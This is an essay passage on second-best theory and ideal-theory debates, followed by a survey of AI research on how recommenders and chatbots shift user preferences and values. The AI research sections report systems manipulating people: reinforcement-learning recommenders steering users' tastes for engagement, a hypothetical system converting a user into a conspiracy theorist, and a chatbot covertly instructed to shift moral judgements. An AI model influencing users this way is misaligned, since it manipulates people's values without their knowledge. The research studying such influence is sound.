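Economists have a more exact account of why a step towards an ideal can make things worse. An economy is at a Pareto optimum when nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off, and it has to meet several conditions to get there. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that when a government can't meet all of these conditions, meeting as many as it can isn't necessarily best.

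In their model, F(x₁, …, xₙ) measures the benefit people get from the amounts x₁ to xₙ of different goods, and Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 represents the limits on what the economy can produce. At the optimum,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i from 1 to n − 1,

where Fᵢ is the extra benefit from slightly more of good i, and Φᵢ is the extra demand that this places on the economy's productive capacity. Each equation means that the rate at which people would be willing to exchange two goods equals the rate at which the economy can produce one instead of the other. Now suppose that something, perhaps a monopoly, forces F₁/Fₙ to equal kΦ₁/Φₙ, where k is not 1. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the best outcome still available will usually violate the other equations too, because the amounts of the other goods affect how much harm the first distortion does.

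A factory example with invented numbers is less mathematical. Buyers would pay almost $100 for the first tonne of a chemical and about a dollar less for each tonne after that. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $40 worth of damage to a river. The ideal output is 40 tonnes, because buyers would pay less than the full $60 for any tonne beyond that. Competing firms would produce this amount if they had to pay a tax of $40 per tonne. The table shows the output and net benefit under four arrangements. Net benefit is the value to buyers minus the costs of production and damage.

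| | No pollution tax | $40 pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 tonnes, $800 | 20 tonnes, $600 |
| Competition | 80 tonnes, $0 | 40 tonnes, $800 |

A monopoly holds back output to keep its price high, which in this example limits pollution to the right amount without a tax. If the government introduces competition but no tax, output doubles and the net benefit falls from $800 to nothing. If it introduces the tax but leaves the monopoly in place, output falls too far. Either reform alone removes one departure from the ideal but lowers the net benefit, while making both keeps it at $800. The two faults cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here, but even a partial cancellation can make a single reform harmful. This is also one way for Gaus's landscape to become rugged, because a government that made one reform at a time would have to pass through a valley, where the net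 benefit is lower.

Hinsch warns against applying this theorem directly to justice, because "optimum condition" can mean two things. In Lipsey and Lancaster's work, it means something that helps cause a good result, such as free trade. In an argument about justice, it might also mean a criterion for what makes the result good. In the factory example, competition and the tax are causes, and net benefit is the criterion. Adding another of these causes can make things worse, but a higher net benefit is always better by that criterion.

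The theory of the second best is therefore a good reason not to treat an ideal as a checklist of institutions, but it is not an objection to using an ideal as a source of criteria. Rawls can largely accept the theory because, as Valentini notes, different societies may need different institutions to satisfy his principles.

### Wiens's objection to ideal guidance

Wiens thinks even Rawls's principles depend too much on circumstances to guide people in an unjust society. He divides a political theory into three parts. Evaluative criteria are the basic things people care about, such as freedom, security and equality. Empirical constraints are assumptions about what is possible. Directive principles, like Rawls's, set out what people must, may and must not do to satisfy the criteria as far as the constraints allow.

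Against the target view, Wiens argues that such principles add no information about where reform should lead. Let P_R be the principles of the best society under Rawls's favourable assumptions, and P_F the principles of the best society that people could actually bring about. Reformers who want a long-term goal need P_F. They could use P_R if they knew the two were the same, but Wiens says they can establish this only by working out P_F, and then they no longer need P_R. If they find that P_R is impossible and decide to get as close to it as they can, they still need P_F to check that the closest achievable principles are the best ones.

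A stopped clock illustrates the argument. A man who can tell whether it is right only by looking at a working clock learns nothing about the time from the stopped one. But someone with no better clock can still use one that usually runs a few minutes slow, even if she can't prove that it is close to the right time on a particular day. Wiens doubts that anyone will work out P_F. If he is right, reformers have to rely on imperfect evidence, which could include P_R. Defenders of P_R would need some reason to think that what is best in favourable conditions usually resembles what is best in worse ones. They can't simply assume this, because of the problem of the second best.

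Wiens argues against the benchmark view by comparing two societies that protect basic liberties and fair opportunity equally well. The ratios below are his, but the dollar amounts are invented.

| | Share of the worst-off | Share of the richest |
|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | $20,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Society 2 | $18,000 | $900,000 |

In both societies, rich investors can easily move their money abroad, and threaten to do so unless the government cuts their taxes and rewrites regulations in their favour. Society 1 gives in. Society 2 refuses and strictly limits inequality. Rawls's rule about benefiting the worst-off favours Society 1, where the worst-off have $2,000 more. Wiens thinks Society 2 better expresses respect for everyone's freedom and equality, which the rule was supposed to do. The rule may work well among citizens who want to act justly, as Rawls assumes they do, but not where the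 rich threaten everyone else.

Some people will disagree, especially if they could use the extra $2,000. But when they argue about whether the money matters more than standing up to the investors, they are appealing to something more basic than Rawls's rule. This supports Wiens's claim that people should rank options by their basic criteria, not by principles designed for a different society.

The best reply is that those basic criteria can come from the work of constructing an ideal. Erman and Möller argue in "Is Ideal Theory Useless for Nonideal Theory?" (2022) that people who construct an ideal also have to analyse concepts and weigh values against one another. Rawls had to work out how freedom and equality fit together, and people can use this work to judge which of two societies is fairer in present conditions, without aiming at his well-ordered society or applying his principles unchanged.

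In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) calls their criticisms "largely correct" and narrows his claim. He now distinguishes constructing an ideal, which may help people clarify what they value, from the resulting principles. He still denies that these principles give people a goal or a way to rank their options, because the right balance between values can change with circumstances. Where inequality is vast, for example, a government may reasonably restrict some freedoms that it should leave alone in a more equal society.

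In the same reply, Wiens separates what people should bring about from what they should try to bring about. A student who aims for full marks may learn more than one who aims for a pass, even if she never gets full marks. An unreachable political ideal might be useful in the same way, but Wiens says its defenders have to show this by comparing the likely results of aiming at it with those of aiming at something else. In a 2025 book from Oxford University Press, Wiens still holds that models of idealised societies can't show people how things should be or where to go, but can help them interpret concepts.

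An imagined society can clarify a criterion by leaving out something that accompanies it in real societies. Valentini's example is affirmative action. Someone who supports quotas can imagine a society without prejudice and ask whether she would still want them. If she wouldn't, she probably values quotas as a remedy for unfair treatment. If she would, she must have another reason, perhaps that she thinks every group should have members in positions of power. She learns something about her own values without supposing that prejudice will ever disappear.

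### What survives on each side

People can rank many pairs of societies without identifying the best one. This is Sen's central claim, and none of his critics refutes it. They don't refute his warning about resemblance either.

Sen's critics are right that comparisons depend on criteria, and that people may choose badly if they consider only the next step. Ideals can help with both problems. *Nonideal Theory as Ideology* argues that philosophers whose method excludes utopian thinking risk entrenching an unjust status quo. An eighteenth-century reformer who considered only the laws then under discussion might have compared harsher and milder rules for punishing slaves without asking whether anyone should own slaves. Sen's method would let her compare abolition with the other options, but only after someone had thought of it.

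The case for treating an ideal as a destination is weaker. Reformers who want to give up a nearby gain to pursue the ideal need good evidence that the ideal society would be much better, that people could get there, and that the losses on the way would be bearable. Without such evidence, the nearby gain is usually the better choice, even if it leads away from the ideal.

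## Modelling how preferences would change without the AI system

Engineers who want to stop a system from changing people's preferences must give their program something specific to compare those preferences with, whereas philosophers can discuss an ideal without expressing it in numbers. AI researchers first used a random feed for this comparison, then an AI system that does nothing, and more recently a simulated society whose assistants do not influence anyone's values.

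### A random feed as a stand-in

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person. Developers increasingly train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score over time. If the score is engagement, such as clicks, the program can raise it by finding out what people like or by shifting their tastes towards something easier to supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect such shifts before a company releases a recommender.

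To say which shifts are suspicious, Carroll and colleagues needed an account of how tastes would change anyway. Their ideal is an "omniscient" user who fully controls how her preferences develop. She can see and take in everything there is to watch, so she isn't limited to a short, biased list. They say that nobody can ever get data from such a person, so they substitute a user whose feed is random and call the resulting changes in her tastes natural preference shifts.

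They suggest treating the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender at all. The approximation is loose, because someone without a recommender would find things to watch through friends, newspapers and shop windows, none of which are random. And if creators made their videos to please earlier recommenders, even a random selection carries some of that influence. The random feed is no closer to the ideal, since its user still sees only a few items out of millions, but none of those items are chosen for their effect on her.

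The random feed's one great practical advantage is that a company could build it. The company could give some users a random feed, or estimate from past data how they would respond to one.

### Measuring the distance from natural change

Carroll and colleagues do not claim that natural shifts are good. They say that "we don't know what good shifts are", but that things should not go too badly if a system stays close to shifts people have some reason to trust. They therefore need a way to measure closeness.

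They write a person's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item she chooses as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives xₜ·uₜ, the value she gets from the item. The distance between the preferences she has under a recommender π and her natural preferences is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ(π) − xₜ·uₜ(random)]

where E stands for the average over the different ways things could turn out. In words, D adds up how much more she values the items she chose than she would have valued the same items if she had grown used to a random feed.

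An invented user has two scores, one for how much she likes cooking and one for how much she likes politics. Her recommender has brought her to (0.2, 0.9), but with a random feed she would be at (0.8, 0.3). The table shows how much a single choice adds to D.

| Item she chooses | Value by her actual preferences | Value by her natural preferences | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All politics (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
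| All cooking (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Her preferences have moved equally far in every row. D therefore measures whether the person she would otherwise have been would have enjoyed the same items less, not how much a recommender has changed someone. A recommender could transform her tastes and still keep D at zero if it showed her items that both versions of her liked equally. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace D.

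### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people because nobody can directly observe real users' preferences. Each simulated user's preferences could point in any direction around a circle, and all users started near 130°. Users tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, an idea the researchers adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. The researchers also deliberately made users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there.

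They generated 10,000 ten-step records of users interacting with a mixture of earlier recommenders. They used 7,500 to train a model that predicts people's preferences from the lists they saw and the items they chose, and kept 2,500 to check it. The model could then estimate how preferences would develop under unreleased recommenders, including the random one.

The researchers compared ordinary recommenders, which maximised only engagement, with penalised ones. A penalised recommender maximised the equally weighted sum of three scores: engagement, the value the same items would have had for users with their starting preferences, and the value they would have had for users with their natural preferences. Some systems used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, while others were "myopic" and considered only the next choice. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs for systems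 that trained directly on the simulated users.

| System | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

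Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement (7.49) and the lowest combined measure (6.33). It drove most users into one small region of the circle, while users with a random feed stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the combined measure rose to 16.05. D, the engagement column minus the natural column, fell from 8.58 to 0.71.

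The penalised system was trained to maximise the combined measure, so the rise in that measure was expected and is weaker evidence than it looks. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but by their figures it was about 30%, enough for a company that depends on advertising to notice. The penalised system also showed items that suited people's starting preferences (6.21) better than their natural ones (4.57). Part of its success therefore came from serving those starting preferences, although the paper warns against trying to keep preferences static.

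A company would not have direct access to its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained and scored systems with the learned model alone. The model still correctly ranked the penalised system above the ordinary one, but it overestimated the ordinary system's combined measure, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. It also got the sign of that system's score by natural preferences wrong, estimating 1.48 when the true score was −1.83.

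These results come from simulated users who followed rules the researchers had written. Real people change their minds because of what they learn about the world as well as what they expect from a feed, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to real people.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace the random feed with inaction and apply the idea to AI systems in general. They start from the usual mathematical model of an AI agent, in which the agent acts step by step and a reward function scores each action. This function is normally fixed, but they let it vary with the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.

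To say that a system influenced someone, they argue, one has to say relative to what. Their answer is the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. Over H steps a person passes through a series of cognitive states, θ₀ to θ_{H−1}, and chance may affect which ones. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible series when the system follows π_noop:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

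A policy π influences the person if it makes these probabilities different in any way:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Suppose a man has a 20% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist within a year if his AI assistant does nothing. An assistant that raises the chance to 35% influences him, and so does one that lowers it to 5%. The definition also covers changes that nobody intended. It specifies only when a change is attributed to the assistant and does not imply that such influence is bad.

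Inaction is easy to define for an assistant that can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can show either ordinary news or clickbait. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked items by readers' votes would probably show it by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait as the default, showing ordinary news would have counted as influence.

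The inaction policy also changes much less than a world without AI would. Like the Facebook study described earlier, it removes one influence on a person and leaves the society around them unchanged.

### The conspiracy example

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his original state if it then does nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the same four payoffs in a second story, about a personal trainer, which they describe as mathematically identical.

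| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Score by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but the conspiracy-theorist Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing the theory.

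Many recommenders count each click as it comes, so they score each action by the preferences the person has at that moment. In effect, they maximise what the paper calls real-time reward. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he still has his original preferences, so the score is −100. From then on he likes what he sees, and each step scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
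|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans only two steps ahead will leave Bob alone, but one that plans three or more will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards, he would sincerely give high ratings.

Natural reward evolution gives a different result. Bob would keep his original preferences if the system did nothing, so those are his natural preferences. A designer who scores every action by them will get a system that never shows him conspiracy theories. The world without the system gives the designer a judgement that, unlike the ratings, the system has not influenced.

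### Why natural preferences are not always the right judge

The personal trainer example shows how much this result depends on the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can do nothing or nudge her to exercise, and she does not want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she is glad it nudged her and wants more nudges, even for times when she will be tired and will not want them. The payoffs are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so a system that follows Diana's natural preferences never nudges her.

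Many people would think that nudging Diana is acceptable and converting Bob is not. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no general rule based only on that structure can support both judgments. Anyone who treats the cases differently must be relying on something else, perhaps that exercise is good for Diana or that the conspiracy theories are false. Knowing how each person would have developed without the system does not provide that reason.

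Scoring by natural preferences also gives up any improvement that a person would not have reached on her own. In symbols, the objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives when the system takes action aₜ in situation sₜ and the situation becomes sₜ₊₁. All the probabilities in front of it come from the world where the system does nothing. Suppose a man believes that he deserves to be lonely, and would still believe it in five years without help. A therapy chatbot that follows this objective has to score its advice by that belief, and his gratitude at losing it would not count. As the paper observes, changing people may be the main reason to use such a system in therapy or education.

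The objective does not even rule out harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy. If his AI assistant does nothing, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. Writing poetry would be best according to these natural preferences, so the assistant keeps urging him to write. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. The assistant continues anyway, because it still judges his life by the preferences he would have had if it had left him alone.

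One response is to forbid any influence on people's preferences, which must develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. Within that limit, the system can please people as much as possible. This protects Bob and Derek, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

In the same year as the random-feed paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed something similar for AI agents in general. Designers pick out the parts of the world they don't want an agent to steer, such as a user's opinions, and score its actions as if those parts followed a "natural" distribution. The agent then gains nothing by steering them. It may still change them by accident, and Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar's simulated recommender illustrates this.

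### Asking every possible self to agree

The 2024 paper also offers a test that allows some influence. It calls a policy unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could come to have ranks the policy at least as high as inaction. If EU_θ(π) is the total score that a person in state θ would expect from policy π, the condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy of the system could bring about. The test resembles Sen's practice of keeping only the comparisons on which all criteria agree, except that here one side of every comparison is inaction.

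In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI system can encourage him towards either or leave him stuck. He would prefer whichever career he took up, but all his possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. Both policies of encouragement therefore pass the test. The test does not rank them, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how a system should choose between them.

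Bob's two selves have no such common ground. Over three steps, his original self scores inaction at 30 and constant conspiracy theories at −300, while his other self scores inaction at −300 and constant conspiracy theories at 300. Showing conspiracy theories at only some steps would not help, because each such step lowers the original Bob's score by 110 points compared with inaction, so only inaction passes. The same holds for Diana, whose tired self can veto every nudge.

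The test often permits only inaction because it gives a veto to every state in Θ, including states that the system could produce, whether or not it ever would. Suppose a reading tutor for adults could, if it tried, turn a student into someone who despises books. That hypothetical student would rate the lessons below inaction, so the lessons fail the test, even if every student the tutor has taught or ever will teach is glad to have learned. A more persuasive system therefore has fewer permissible policies, since each new kind of person it could create adds another veto. It makes some sense to be more cautious with a more persuasive system, but in this example the caution would stop the tutor from teaching people to read.

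Unanimity does not guarantee acceptable means either. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks too little water, and an AI system can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. This policy passes the unanimity test, though Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. They acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about being changed, since a person can score what the system does but not the shift from one set of preferences to another.

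The test also treats inaction as a safe default, which it may not be. If a man is miserable and one of his possible selves would rather he stayed that way, a system that follows the test will leave him miserable. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very conservative. They suggest that when only inaction passes, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

They compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They assumed that designers already knew every set of preferences a person could have and exactly how each policy would change them, including what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Even with this knowledge, what the system should do depended on the objective chosen, so knowing more about the world without the system would not have settled the question.

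### A simulated society with the influence switched off

The 2022 and 2024 models each deal with one person and one system. In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues extended the question to a whole population, using the simulation whose equation appeared earlier. In that equation, α is how strongly an assistant pulls its user's values towards its own estimate of them. By default, the simulation runs for 10,000 steps with 1,000 people, each of whom has a personal assistant and values along 60 dimensions. Conditions keep changing, which changes the values that would serve people best.

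The paper compares a "free user", whose α is zero, with users whose assistants pull on their values, and the free user follows the changing conditions more closely. For a single user and steadily changing conditions, Tomašev and colleagues also derive the size of the gap. Written as a number of steps, a user's values are behind the conditions by

1/w + α/(λw)

where w is how quickly people learn from their conditions and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of their values. The first term is the delay people would have anyway, and the second is what the assistant adds. With the paper's default settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the figures are as follows.

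| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Steps behind the conditions | Steps due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 (the default) | 40 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 80 |

Any pull adds to the delay, and the paper proves that the total error always rises with α. An assistant that updates faster does less harm. If λ were 0.5, the default pull would add only 4 steps.

A free user still differs from a person without AI, however, because setting α to zero removes the assistant's pull on her values but she still delegates tasks to it. How often she delegates depends on the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them, and α does not change this gap. With the default settings and steady change, she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time. It acts on an estimate 30 steps behind the conditions, while her own values are only 20 steps behind. The comparison isolates one way AI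 affects people and leaves the rest of the AI-using society unchanged.

### How the rest of society changes the comparison

In the basic simulation, conditions change at the same rate whatever people value. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a version in which institutions respond to people's values, so that assistants that hold people back also hold back the society around them. They call this double stagnation. If outside forces alone would move conditions at speed v, then conditions actually move at

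v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

where κ is how strongly institutions respond. Suppose κ is 0.05, v is 0.002 per step, and the other settings are the defaults. With α at zero, conditions move at half of v, and with α at 0.1 they move at a third of it. After 600 steps at these speeds, the first society has moved 0.6 and the second 0.4.

Someone living in the second society would have trouble noticing the assistants' effect. People's values there are about 0.027 away from the conditions around them, compared with 0.020 in the first society. But the two societies have ended up 0.2 apart, and we can see this only by comparing with the run without the pull. This is the strongest argument in these models for considering the world without AI, because comparing people with their present surroundings would miss most of what the assistants had done.

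The run without AI influence can also stop people from blaming AI for too much. In another version of the model, companies build their own fixed values into every assistant, which pulls all users towards the same point. Suppose the different conditions in two communities would lead their members to values of +1 and −1 if nothing else affected them. Suppose also that members of the two communities influence one another with a strength of 0.05, and that the assistants pull everyone towards zero with the same strength. The paper's formula then puts the communities at +0.25 and −0.25, which makes the difference between them three-quarters smaller. Without the assistants' pull, they would be at about +0.33 and −0.33, so social influence alone would remove about two-thirds of the difference. Without this comparison, people could attribute the whole three-quarters reduction to the assistants.

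The assistants' share of the change depends on what else is in the model. If the communities had no influence on each other, the same assistants would move them from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5. The same pull therefore accounts for a change of 0.5 in one society and about 0.08 in another. A figure for the effect of AI measures its effect in a particular society, so it could not simply be applied to another country or decade.

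### Which way the change ought to go

The simulation assumes that people do better the closer their values are to those that suit current conditions. The run with α at zero shows how much of the delay comes from the assistants, but the delay counts as a loss only because this assumption makes the direction of change right. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model cannot distinguish a healthy change from a harmful one. They mention the erosion of human rights protections as a case where a strong tie to older values might protect people.

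With the default settings, an assistant would keep its user 20 steps further behind her society whether that society was learning to tolerate religious minorities or to persecute them. The equations, the free user and the measured effect would be the same in both cases, just as Bob's payoffs were the same as Diana's.

The remedy the paper explores depends on the same assumption. Its adaptive assistant weakens its pull when the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions, and restores it once her values have caught up. In the simulation, this lets people give up outdated values after a sudden change. Tomašev and colleagues note that a real assistant would have to estimate from indirect evidence which values suit current conditions. If it estimated them correctly in the persecuting society, it would weaken its pull just when its user's older values were protecting her neighbours.

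## What experiments on chatbots and values can show

Simulated users change in the ways their programmers specify, so evidence that AI changes people's values has to come from people. Researchers have looked for it in laboratory trials, records of real conversations, and the behaviour of large online communities. Each method needs a proxy for people whom AI has not influenced.

### A trial on moral judgements

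*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time.

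For four of the scenarios, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by asking about the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter view by pointing out harms and duties. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. In the other four scenarios, which served as the control, the chatbot discussed a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

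| Condition | People | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because 21 participants never received arguments for a stricter view. Ratings rose by 1.25 points in the strict condition and fell by half a point in the lenient one, while the control ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues also report the changes as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. In the strict condition, d was 1.58 just after the conversation. The figure for the follow-up two weeks later is 2.27 in the results section but 2.07 in the abstract. In the lenient condition, d was 0.83 just after the conversation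 and 1.05 at the follow-up.

The third ratings did not differ significantly from the second in either condition, so the data are better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. The abstract, however, describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks.

Even the evidence that the persuasion lasted has a weakness. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one next time, whether or not anyone has talked to them, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like persuasion. To check, Teng and colleagues compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Only the persuaded ratings moved during the session, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, control ratings that had started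 above 5 also fell, while the persuaded ones stayed about the same. The researchers take this to show that the persuasion persisted, but the gap between the two narrowed, so some of the lenient shift at two weeks would probably have happened anyway. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scenario would have avoided this problem.

The title's phrase "human moral values" is also broader than the ratings can support. The researchers picked scenarios that a pilot group had found moderately immoral, and that group's average confidence in its judgements was only between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Someone who comes to judge a manager's favouritism less harshly has not necessarily changed her mind about fairness. Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment, and those ratings changed much less consistently.

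Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

They also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, but they did not include a human persuader. An experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) did. On a question about college tuition, part of a set on immigration, a chatbot and human persuasion moved answers by about the same amount (0.155 and 0.157) compared with a placebo group. At a later follow-up, which about a third of participants missed, both effects had shrunk to about 0.07.

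Chatbots may change people's opinions even when they aren't instructed to persuade. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and could occur even when the summaries were accurate.

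### Value judgements in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people let a chatbot make moral judgements for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They count a value judgement as distorted when it is not authentic to the person's own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and an AI assistant pressures her, without her realising it, into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment. Her judgement would be equally distorted if the assistant had pressured her into putting the environment first. The standard is her own values, regardless of what society as a whole would have valued without AI.

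A transcript seldom reveals a person's own values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for distortion. They judged this by how far the user handed moral questions over to Claude. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| Potential for distorted value judgements | What happens in the conversation | Rate |
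|---|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user clarify her own values | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion but keeps authority over the judgement | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

At the last of these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. But the boundaries between levels are rough. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's rating, a standard that would treat "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

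The moderate and severe groups together contained 7,883 conversations. Users in them nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and most often wanted Claude to judge people in their lives. Claude called some partners toxic or manipulative and told users to leave them, and users rarely objected.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user returning to say she regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements. They warn that some may have gone undetected, because people may not notice that their values have changed, or may notice and not tell Claude. The method can detect a change in values only if the person comes to reject it, because the transcript of someone happy with her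 new values will look like that of someone who was helped.

The study therefore attributes a risk to AI but does not measure how much AI changed people's values. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative, accepts its answer that he is, and leaves him. If her sister would have told her the same thing, Claude may have made no difference to her judgement, but the study would rate the conversation the same either way. To estimate Claude's effect, researchers would need to know what similar women concluded without it. And if she had been asking chatbots for advice for years, even the values she considers her own might partly reflect the chatbots' influence.

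To look for changes over time, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of all kinds became more common over that year. The researchers could not say why. People may have come to rely on Claude more, but the kind of people who gave feedback may also have changed.

### Looking for effects on whole populations

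Values might also change through a loop in which people influence AI models and the models influence people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people who all try to estimate the same quantity. The people make their own measurements and also consult the AI, which bases its answer on everyone's current beliefs. The people treat this answer as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

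Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the AI's. The group eventually finds the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and becomes certain of something false if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the error dies out. With both at 0.2, it is 4 and the error feeds on itself. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so millions of users do not automatically push the product above 1. The people in the model never talk to one another, and their question has a correct answer, which not everyone thinks is true of moral questions.

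The researchers looked for signs of such a loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, on a public website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If newer versions feed people's own opinions back to them, variety should start to fall faster when the website switches to a new version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at that date would suggest the switch caused it.

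On their main measure, Qiu and colleagues found that the trend in variety bent downward at all three switches between GPT versions they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six tests pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People can also stop asking a chatbot about religion without changing their religious views. The test compares each version of GPT with the one before it, so it includes no period without AI.

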